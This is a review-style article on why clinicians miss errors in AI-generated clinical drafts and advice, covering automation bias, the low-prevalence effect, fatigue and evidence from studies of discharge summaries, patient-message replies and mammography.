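# Designing clinical decision-support outputs so that tired clinicians do not miss their errors

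## How clinicians check machine output, and why checking fails

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient to use in making a decision. Some of its output is advice, meaning a suggested diagnosis, category, score or treatment. The rest consists of drafts, such as visit notes, discharge summaries or replies to patients, which a clinician has to check and sign before they take effect.

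The reading printed at the top of an electrocardiogram is a familiar example of machine advice. The machine traces the heart's electrical activity, and an algorithm interprets the trace, for instance as "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners. The doctor should look at the trace before acting on the reading. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients got heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

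The visit note is a common example of a machine-written draft. A microphone records the consultation, software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a note under the usual headings. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects what looks wrong, and signs it, a process hospitals call "review and sign". The signed note becomes part of the patient's record, and the next doctor or pharmacist will treat it as the clinician's own statement.

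A clinician who reviews a draft properly reads it for sense, which takes a minute or so, and compares it with its source (the conversation, the chart, the laboratory results), which takes much longer. A hurried clinician can read the draft but skip the comparison, and the signed note looks the same either way.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. In *Automation bias*, the standard review of the subject in medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) distinguish two errors it can lead clinicians to make. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when a prescribing system shows an alert for a drug interaction that does not exist and the doctor withholds a drug the patient needs. An omission error is failing to act because the system was silent, as when two drugs do interact but no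 alert appears, and the doctor prescribes both without looking further.

Auditors of machine-written notes also use "commission" and "omission" for faults in the text, which can be confusing. Here, a "false statement" is a wrong or unsupported passage in the draft, a "missing fact" is something the draft should contain but does not, and "commission" and "omission" refer only to what the clinician does.

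Goddard and colleagues gathered 74 studies from health care and other fields, and found that the person, the software, the task and the surroundings all affected the strength of automation bias. They also noted that most research shows people perform better with decision support than without it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that correct alerts sharply cut prescribing errors, so a doctor who trusts the alerts is usually right to do so. But the same habit carries over to wrong alerts, which look no different from correct ones.

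Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system's output too little to notice when the system fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found complacency where people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both, because the person has stopped looking or looks without taking in what would contradict the machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the circumstances in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors: a system that has been reliable so far, several concurrent tasks and the end of a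 shift. These circumstances routinely occur together in a busy clinic with good software.

### Catches and false alarms

Measuring how well a check works requires recording separately whether each output contains an error and whether the reviewer flags it.

| | The output contains an error | The output contains no error |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer flags or corrects it** | Catch | False alarm |
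| **The reviewer signs it as it stands** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate, calculated from the left-hand column alone, is the share of errors in the output that someone corrects before the output takes effect. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the right-hand column, is the share of error-free outputs that a check flags.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each. A clinician who corrects 35 of the 50 has a catch rate of 70%. The same clinician also queries 19 of the 950 error-free drafts, a false-alarm rate of 2%. A colleague who signs everything unread makes the right call on 950 of the 1,000 drafts, an accuracy of 95%, but has a catch rate of zero. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reviewing when errors are rare.

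When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 drafts contain an error, and a check has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will flag 8 faulty drafts and about 50 sound ones. About six in seven flags are wrong, so a clinician who works through them soon has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong too.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to split a reviewer's performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell a faulty item from a sound one. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling an item faulty. A reviewer who sets a higher criterion raises fewer false alarms but misses more faulty items, even if their sensitivity stays the same, so a skilled clinician can still catch few errors.

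### What happens when errors are rare

The oldest laboratory evidence on why checking fails comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1948 paper *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, which Shalev (2022) revisited in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. British military personnel watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and reported the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the fewer double steps they detected and the longer they took to respond. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. Shorter working periods, breaks and feedback on performance reduced it, and amphetamines did so temporarily.

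Unlike Mackworth's watchers, a clinician checking a queue of drafts sets the pace and can go back, and reading is more active than staring at a dial. But both tasks involve a long run of items that need no response.

Apart from any effect of time spent, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target among distractors and changed only how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays and 30% when they appeared in 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more at a prevalence of 10% or below. Professional training does not prevent the effect. *Reducing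 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether low prevalence changes sensitivity or the criterion. The criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not change reliably. People could still tell a target from a distractor, but they had come to expect no target and wanted more evidence before reporting one. A leading account adds a second threshold, for quitting. The rarer the target, the sooner people stop searching a display and move to the next, which for a clinician reviewing a draft means signing it.

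Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, so the pooled figure may be too high. It may also overstate the effect in clinical work, because many of the experiments told people after every display whether they had been right, and clinicians seldom get such feedback on each note they sign. Caruso and colleagues found a markedly larger shift in the experiments that gave this feedback. When targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to stop expecting anything. In two of the applied tasks that the meta-analysis discusses, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback.

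Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, reached a different conclusion. Their 60 participants searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls and received no feedback. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. The group with rare targets still missed a larger share of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. So rarity can lower the catch rate in at least two ways, by changing what people expect and by letting their attention drift. Attention can drift during tedious work even without feedback, so drift is the more likely of the two in a clinician's inbox.

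Nearly all of this work used pictures, such as letters, shapes, luggage and medical images. None of the stimulus types in the meta-analysis was a page of prose. The closest clinical observation comes from a paper by Heudel and colleagues. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites it for the finding that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages acceptance by default. This agrees with the laboratory results, although "low-prevalence" here refers to rare kinds of case, not rare software errors.

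### Why a fluent draft is hard to proofread

An error in a machine-written note often looks like the correct text around it, whereas the target in a search experiment at least looks different from its surroundings. Suppose the chart gives a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug as 25 mg and the draft has 50 mg, also a common dose. The sentence is grammatical, medically sensible and where a reader expects it, so someone reading for meaning has no reason to stop there. A misspelt drug name would have been safer because it would have stood out.

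Fluency may do further harm by making the text seem trustworthy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that confident, well-formed language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related study by Ong and colleagues, in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they were more confident and rated the mental burden lower, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. A clinician's confidence after reading the output is therefore poor evidence that the output is right.

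Missing facts are even harder to notice. If the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the draft omits it, there is no wrong word to catch. The clinician can find the omission only by working out from memory or the recording what the note should contain, then looking for each item. That amounts to composing the note again, which is the work the software was bought to save.

Comparing each statement with its source takes time and effort. Suppose a visit note contains 40 statements and it takes 15 seconds to find the passage in the transcript that supports each one. A full check takes ten minutes, which may well be longer than writing the note by hand. No clinician with a full patient list will do that, so they check only the statements that look doubtful, and a fluent draft contains few of those.

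*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) provides the best evidence that the difficulty of checking matters in its own right. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and kept 40, all evaluations in which people could have done the task by hand and verified the automation. They then rated how complex each task was to verify. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where verification was complex. The prevailing view among human-factors researchers had been that it occurs only when people juggle several tasks. If Lyell and Coiera are right, giving clinicians a quiet room and no other tasks will not be enough to prevent automation bias while each statement remains laborious to check.

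The evidence for this theory is limited. Only 6 of the 40 studies came from health care, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. Task complexity is not the same as the complexity of checking the output, but the result does not support the theory.

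There is better evidence about what people do when they stop checking. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded whether participants opened the drug references that would have exposed a wrong alert. Fewer participants opened the relevant references when they had incorrect decision support than when they had none, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors of both omission and commission. Participants who made omission errors also reported a lower mental load, which is more consistent with having handed the work over than with being overwhelmed by it. Lyell and Coiera's review had proposed reducing cognitive load as a remedy. The participants' reports suggest reducing the effort of verification in particular, since a task may feel easier because nobody is checking the output.

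### When the model improves

The search experiments suggest that reducing model errors will not by itself solve the problem. On Wolfe's figures, when half of 1,000 displays contain a target, people miss 35 of the 500 targets (7%). When only 1% contain one, they miss 3 of 10 (30%). By analogy, a more accurate model still spares patients some harm and is preferable to a worse one, but the clinician is more likely to miss each error that remains. A catch rate measured on last year's model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for this year's. If a design relies on the clinician to notice a rare error that could kill someone, it relies on its least dependable safeguard.

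This inference from visual search to the reading of clinical text may be wrong or only partly right. Most experiments compared rare targets with targets that appeared in about half of all displays, and no hospital would keep software that made errors that often. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the gap in prevalence. On their slope, going from errors in 5% of drafts to 1% would add only about 0.2 standard deviations to the shift, though they had few data below 1%. So most of the loss may already have happened by the time a product is good enough to sell.

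An experiment could settle whether clinicians miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Clinicians would review drafts under ordinary working conditions, without being told after each one whether they had judged it correctly. Researchers would plant the same errors in one in five drafts for one group and one in a hundred for the other. If both groups caught the same share, the rarity of errors would not matter. Even if it did, clinicians would not miss a larger share of a better model's errors if those were mainly glaring ones, which a tired reader would notice anyway.

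## What clinicians miss when they review AI drafts and advice

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a simpler experiment of this kind, with a single error rate. A patient portal is a website or app where people write to their doctor between visits, and some hospitals now use a language model to draft the replies. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a machine-written reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

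According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. The average physician therefore sent between two and three faulty replies, about one in seven of all the replies they sent. epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. So for each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians changed nothing, and at least four others edited the draft but left the error in.

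In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 17 of the 18 who trusted the drafts had missed at least one. At least four of those 18 did not agree that the drafts were accurate, so they may have trusted them partly for another reason, such as tone (75% found the drafts empathetic).

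All 20 physicians came from one hospital system, and the four errors are a small sample of what a language model can get wrong. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 43% to 82%. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment cannot show whether patients would have received fewer errors without the software. Still, it is one of the few studies of clinical drafts to measure directly how often physicians catch errors, and they caught about one in three.

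### Which false statements get through

A trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, gives a better idea of which errors clinicians miss in review. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers randomised 153 children who were going home to one of two groups. In one group, clinicians assembled the discharge documents from the department's usual templates. In the other, a clinician reviewed a draft written by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with machine-written drafts.

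Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were checking most of them before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 additions the model had made without support in the record (82%, 95% confidence interval 61% to 93%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%, 13% to 48%). The intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the intervals assume that the errors were independent, and the true uncertainty is wider if several came from the same draft or clinician.

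Abbreviations can easily lead to plausible errors. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Clinicians may notice a wrong expansion less readily than an unsupported addition, such as an examination that never took place, because the addition conflicts with their memory of the visit. The wrong expansion replaces something true, so a clinician who knows what the abbreviation meant may read the intended meaning into the text. This explanation is a guess, since the trial recorded what clinicians corrected but not what they were thinking.

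Yesil concludes that counting edits is not a safety check. A hospital that tracked only whether clinicians changed the drafts would have seen edits in 83% of cases and might have felt reassured, even though about three quarters of the wrong expansions went into the final documents.

The remaining errors did little visible harm. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential, and families understood the discharge information equally well in both groups. But 58 drafts are too few to rule out rare harm, since finding no serious discrepancy in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

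### Edited drafts compared with clinicians' own writing

A hospital deciding whether to buy drafting software also needs to know how reviewed drafts compare with what its clinicians write now. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. The "hospital course" is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the patient's stay. For 100 general medical admissions, the researchers took the hospital course written by the patient's own doctors and generated another with a language model built into the record system.

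Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the summaries without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, limits meant to imitate the pressure of a working day. Eight senior hospital doctors then made 200 blind comparisons between pairs of edited summaries.

The edited machine drafts were more complete than the physician-written ones, averaging 3.00 on a scale from −10 to 10 where positive scores favour the machine draft. They did slightly worse on confabulations (invented or erroneous statements), averaging −0.98. The senior doctors saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of the 200 comparisons, preferred the physician-written version in 52 (usually only slightly), and preferred the machine draft in 19.

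Small and colleagues present this as the first evidence that machine drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. However, the residents may have caught the same share of confabulations in both versions and had more to catch in the machine drafts. The study does not report how many confabulations each version contained before editing, so readers cannot calculate the share caught.

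The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the machine drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' versions. The researchers took the smaller figure as a sign of better quality, and the senior doctors agreed with them on completeness. But light editing can also mean that nothing in the text prompted the reader to pause and check it. Simple deference to a computer is an unlikely cause, because the residents didn't know who had written each draft, but fluent text could make readers less likely to pause whoever they think wrote it.

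The system is also out of date. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could take only limited input, so it had to work from summaries of summaries. This often put events in the wrong order, and the senior doctors attributed many of the confabulations to this and to awkward wording. Newer models can read much longer records, and the NYU drafts now cite the clinical notes. The number and mix of errors in a current draft will therefore differ, and nobody can infer from this study how well residents would catch them.

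Review helped more in a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomised 21 physicians in the eye department, of whom 17 took part. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients, either from a template or by editing a draft that a language model had filled in from the record. Expert eye doctors scored each document from 0 to 10 without knowing which group had produced it. They also scored the model's unedited drafts.

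| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Written by a physician alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Draft with no editing | 6.0 | 5.3 |

By these figures, the AI drafts were worse than what the physicians wrote unaided, but became better once the physicians edited them. In the main analysis, edited drafts were statistically significantly better than unaided writing only for referral letters. Editing a draft took about a minute less than writing unaided for summaries and nearly a minute more for letters, but neither difference was significant.

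The scores are less reliable than they look because only one expert rated each case, so agreement between raters could not be checked, and two of the raters had written simulated records. Kyoto University had also developed the software with the company that makes it. More importantly for safety, an overall score cannot show whether a dangerous error remains, since a document could gain two points for better wording and organisation and still contain a wrong dose.

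### Results from live use

The strongest favourable evidence from daily work comes from Stanford, where hospital-course summaries were drafted by MedAgentBrief, an "agentic" system, meaning that the model works through the task in several steps instead of answering a single request. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot with 11 hospital physicians on one inpatient unit, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers judged the summaries to have low potential for harm, and reported modest time savings and less burnout among the physicians.

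The low potential for harm in the pilot is encouraging, since the patients were real and the physicians had other work to do. It is weaker evidence about how well physicians review drafts, because it could come from accurate drafts, careful physicians or both, and the headline results do not separate them. If the drafts were already good, the pilot did little to test what happens when one is badly wrong. Eleven physicians on one unit over ten weeks would also be unlikely to see many rare errors.

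In live use, clinicians can also ignore a draft altogether. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024, and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafted replies to patients. Changes to the model's instructions raised the figure from 12% to 20%.

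When clinicians discard a draft, they also discard any errors in it, and a catch rate measured in a simulation leaves out this protection. If 100 drafts contain 10 errors and clinicians use 20 of the drafts at random, only two of those errors, on average, can reach patients, even if nobody corrects anything. But clinicians do not choose at random. They presumably discard the replies that look wrong or unhelpful, so plausible errors are the most likely to remain. The protection also shrinks as the drafts improve and clinicians use more of them.

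### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech technology for clinical notes, reports a much larger benefit from human review, which reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reader could easily take this to mean that clinicians who check their drafts remove almost all the dangerous errors.

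The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two American health organisations in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, and a professional transcriptionist corrected the text before the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared it with the note at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

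| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages in the review's claim are shares of notes with at least one such error, not shares of errors. Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, or by 91%. Physicians then cut it from 41 to 21, or by 49% (95% confidence interval 34% to 64%). The physicians' reduction is a net figure, because a physician can also introduce an error while editing.

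The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because they received only the errors that the transcriptionists had left, which were probably harder to find. Some of the speech software's mistakes were nonsense that anyone would notice, such as "neck veins are evaluated" in place of "follow up in 3 to 5 d". The physicians removed about half of the clinically significant errors but only 29% of all errors, which suggests that they paid less attention to trivial ones.

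But Zhou and colleagues also found that some physicians may not have reviewed their notes at all. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they usually left a visible blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained such blanks, which anyone could have noticed without clinical skill, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

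A clinic that replaces this arrangement with a language model and a busy doctor loses the trained reviewer, who was responsible for most of the improvement. The drop from 63.6% to 7.8% is good evidence for having a trained person check the draft against the recording, but weak evidence for relying on the clinician's review before signing. Language models also make different mistakes from 2016 speech recognition software, and fewer of those mistakes are gibberish.

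### Missing facts

The simulation studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed also suggest that missing facts are particularly hard to find, but there are few published figures on how often people find them. In the patient-message experiment, the four faulty drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, according to PcMed Project. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem, so no more than 35% dealt with any given omission.

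The dictation study allows a second estimate. After the transcriptionists had finished, 174 deletions remained, meaning words that the physician had said but the note lacked. The signed notes had 133, so physicians reduced deletions by 24%, compared with 32% for all other errors. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and many of the missing words were ordinary English with no clinical importance, so it is weak evidence of how often physicians would miss an omitted allergy.

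Editing an AI draft can make it less complete. At a large teaching hospital in South Korea, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and, after a one-hour break, edited AI drafts. On a five-point scale, the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for completeness (4.23 to 4.03) and correctness (4.38 to 4.20), according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. But the unedited drafts had scored 4.34 for completeness. On balance, the physicians removed more than they added, even though they had just written a note on the same case.

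Some of those cuts may have been sensible, because a complete note is often too long, and 4.23 is still better than the physicians managed alone. In the NYU comparison, too, edited machine drafts were more complete than edited physician summaries. So a draft can omit fewer facts than a clinician would, but clinicians are still poor at noticing what it omits. Buyers who hear only that drafts can be more complete may expect the reviewer to add whatever is missing.

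### Wrong advice

Reviewing AI advice is a different task from reviewing an AI draft. A clinician with enough time can check a draft against its source. A suggested diagnosis or risk category is a judgement about the evidence, so the clinician can test it only by forming their own judgement.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) showed how hard it is for radiologists to catch a wrong suggestion already on the screen. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

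| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested the system only on those cases would have concluded that experience no longer mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong category in more than half the cases, even with the mammogram in front of them.

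The experiment studied how readers respond to suggestions, and there is no obvious reason for readers to have changed. It is now mostly of historical interest as a test of software, since no real AI system made the suggestions. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a radiologist would accept from a product. Anyone who noticed several bad suggestions had good reason to become suspicious, but the readers still followed many of them.

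Hospitals often propose training as the remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians practising in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

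The physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Half of the second group's advice was sound, so this difference probably understates the effect of each error. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it must have scored about 23 to 28 points lower than the first on the altered ones.

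The trial shows that wrong advice can still do considerable damage after 20 hours of instruction, even in a test where the participants had little else to attend to. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course and an untrained group might have done worse. It also does not show that physicians would do better without a language model, because nobody worked unaided.

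A 2026 study of autism diagnosis found a smaller gap, with accuracy of 62.5% when suggestions were correct and 40.0% when they were wrong. Participants given correct suggestions were still wrong in more than a third of cases, so they were not just copying the suggestions. Autism has no laboratory test, and clinicians diagnose it from behaviour and history, which leaves room to disagree with any suggestion. People who often disregard good advice will also disregard some bad advice, so a small gap can reflect general distrust rather than skill in telling right from wrong.

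These designs don't show how often wrong advice occurs in practice, or whether good advice outweighs it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* comes closer. It reports a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups instead of individuals, with a review of 2,000 patient visits. Clinical officers (non-physician clinicians who diagnose and treat patients) were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis when a language model assisted them, with adjusted odds 1.74 times the control group's. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Both confidence intervals were well above 1.

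For each of the most severe alerts, the researchers also recorded how good the advice was, whether the clinician followed it fully, partly or not at all, and whether an expert panel thought that choice was justified. This is a better way to judge reviewing than the rate at which clinicians accept advice, because that rate doesn't show whether the advice they followed or rejected was good.

### Why the results differ

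Only some of the studies measured how many known errors reviewers caught. For mammograms, the last column below shows how often radiologists chose the correct category when the AI suggested a wrong one.

| What people reviewed | How common errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients (simulation) | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% |
| Paediatric discharge drafts, unsupported additions (live) | 22 in 58 drafts | 82% |
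| Paediatric discharge drafts, wrong expansions (live) | 22 in 58 drafts | 27% |
| Dictated notes after a transcriptionist's corrections (live) | 32 of 217 notes | 49% of clinically significant errors |
| Mammograms with a suggested category (simulation) | 12 of 40 images | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

The type of error appears to matter most. In the paediatric trial, clinicians caught one kind of false statement three times as often as another. The department, software and period were the same for both, so differences in setting cannot explain the gap. A single catch rate for a product therefore means little unless the tester says which errors it covers. Testers could correctly report 80% for a system if they used mainly invented examinations, and 30% for the same system if they used mainly wrong expansions.

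Most of these figures probably overstate how many errors clinicians would catch in ordinary use, because errors were so common in the studies. They appeared in 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the main set of mammograms, and half of the altered advice in the diagnostic trial. If people miss a larger share of errors in clinical text when errors are rare, as they did with targets in the search experiments, physicians would catch less than a third of the errors when one in every 100 drafts contains one.

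Simulated studies can overstate or understate how many errors clinicians miss. Participants who know researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual, but they have no patient to protect and no memory of the consultation. The clinicians in the paediatric trial were working with real children, whom they had presumably seen, which may be why they missed so few invented findings. Memory helps less when a resident edits a summary of a patient someone else treated, and least when that patient has had a long stay under several teams.

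Having the source at hand helps only if people use it and it can show whether the output is right. The transcriptionists' whole task was to compare the text with a recording they could replay. The Kyoto physicians worked from short simulated records and could copy passages straight into the document. Checking was easy in both cases, and the results were good. The radiologists also had their source in view, but they had to interpret the image to determine its category, with a wrong answer already beside it.

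The studies disagree partly because the favourable ones mostly rated whole documents, while the unfavourable ones counted particular errors. An edited AI summary can deserve a higher score than a doctor's own because it is better organised and more complete, yet still contain a wrong drug name that the reviewer missed. Designers can use the ratings to help decide whether drafting is worth having at all, and the error counts to judge how much protection the review step adds.

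### Whether any of this concerns tired clinicians

None of these results separates tired reviewers from rested ones. The NYU residents worked under time pressure, with three minutes for each summary, but rested reviewers can be short of time too. The Stanford pilot reported on burnout, a lasting state that differs from the tiredness that builds up over a shift.

The Kyoto trial came closest to testing the effect of fatigue, though by accident. Every physician produced 12 documents from the same cases in the same order, and Takayama and colleagues name fatigue as a possible influence on the results. The order was fixed, so they could not tell whether a later document was worse because the writer was tired or because the case was harder. Practice may also have improved the later documents.

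The live studies must have included tired clinicians, since they took place in working hospitals. The dictation study reported a median delay of more than 23 hours between the transcriptionist returning a note and the physician signing it, but not how long each physician had been on duty. A hospital could test whether fatigue affects catch rates by matching signature times with the rota and comparing the rates early and late in the shift. It would need many more errors than the 44 in the paediatric trial, because splitting those by type and hour would leave only a few in each group.

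## What fatigue and time pressure do to checking

"Fatigue" can mean at least four things, and all four may apply to a doctor checking a discharge summary at five in the morning. She has been awake too long, her body clock is near its lowest point, she has spent an hour clearing her inbox without a break, and she saw a full shift of patients before that.

| Kind of fatigue | How researchers measure it | What it does to detection |
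|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss (many hours awake) | Hours awake, wrist-worn activity monitors, sleepiness ratings, reaction-time tests | Slows responses and makes attention lapse, especially in monotonous work |
| Time on task (one activity without a break) | Performance in successive periods of the same task | Raises misses of rare signals (the vigilance decrement) |
| Time of day (the body clock) | Clock time, ideally with hours awake held constant | Lowers alertness at night, though most night studies also involve sleep loss |
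| Accumulated workload (cases and decisions so far) | Counts of cases, ratings of mental effort | Uncertain, because heavy shifts are often long ones too |

Long hours awake can make people feel sleepy even when time on task does not. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 American military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and gave them four long sessions of visual search. Average sleepiness ratings doubled from the first morning to the second, but only three ratings changed between the start and end of a session, although sessions typically lasted more than an hour. A hospital therefore can't tell much about how tired a doctor is from the start time of her shift alone.

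### Whether tired people rely more on automation

A 2011 experiment by psychologists in Berlin found that tired people left less of the thinking to the machine, although it seems natural to expect they would leave more. The experiment is the most direct test of how fatigue affects this reliance.

In the experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. They could accept a diagnosis at once or first open the readings needed to check it. Each student worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers warned the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect. The aid's only wrong diagnosis came late in the second session, which was during the day for half the students and at night for the other half.

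Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis by day accepted it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. At night the students also opened more of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis (97%, against 92% by day) and took about three seconds longer before acting. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 7 to 61 percentage points. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sleepy people simply defer to automation.

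The extra care took effort, so at night the students rated the work as more demanding and responded more slowly to a side task. Some students had a more powerful aid that also carried out repairs once they approved the diagnosis. These students had more trouble at night when they had to return to working without it.

The researchers interpreted the results using the theory of compensatory control, which holds that tired people protect the task they consider most important and let lesser tasks slip. The theory is less reassuring for clinicians. The students' main task was getting the diagnosis right, but a doctor at the end of a shift may see the patient in the next bay as her main task and the paperwork as a side task, and would then be less careful about checking the draft.

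Checking was also easier for the students than it is for most clinicians. An alarm signalled every fault, and the students could open all the evidence with a few clicks. Doctors reading a note get no alert when a sentence needs checking.

Smith and colleagues' search experiment likewise showed no sign that tired people defer more to software. Trained participants looked for threats in sonar images of the sea floor, using software that marked likely targets, sometimes wrongly. With the software, they found 79% of the main targets when alert and 78% after a night without sleep. After the sleepless night, their false-alarm rate, which included accepting wrong marks, fell from 82% to 73%, and they trusted the software less.

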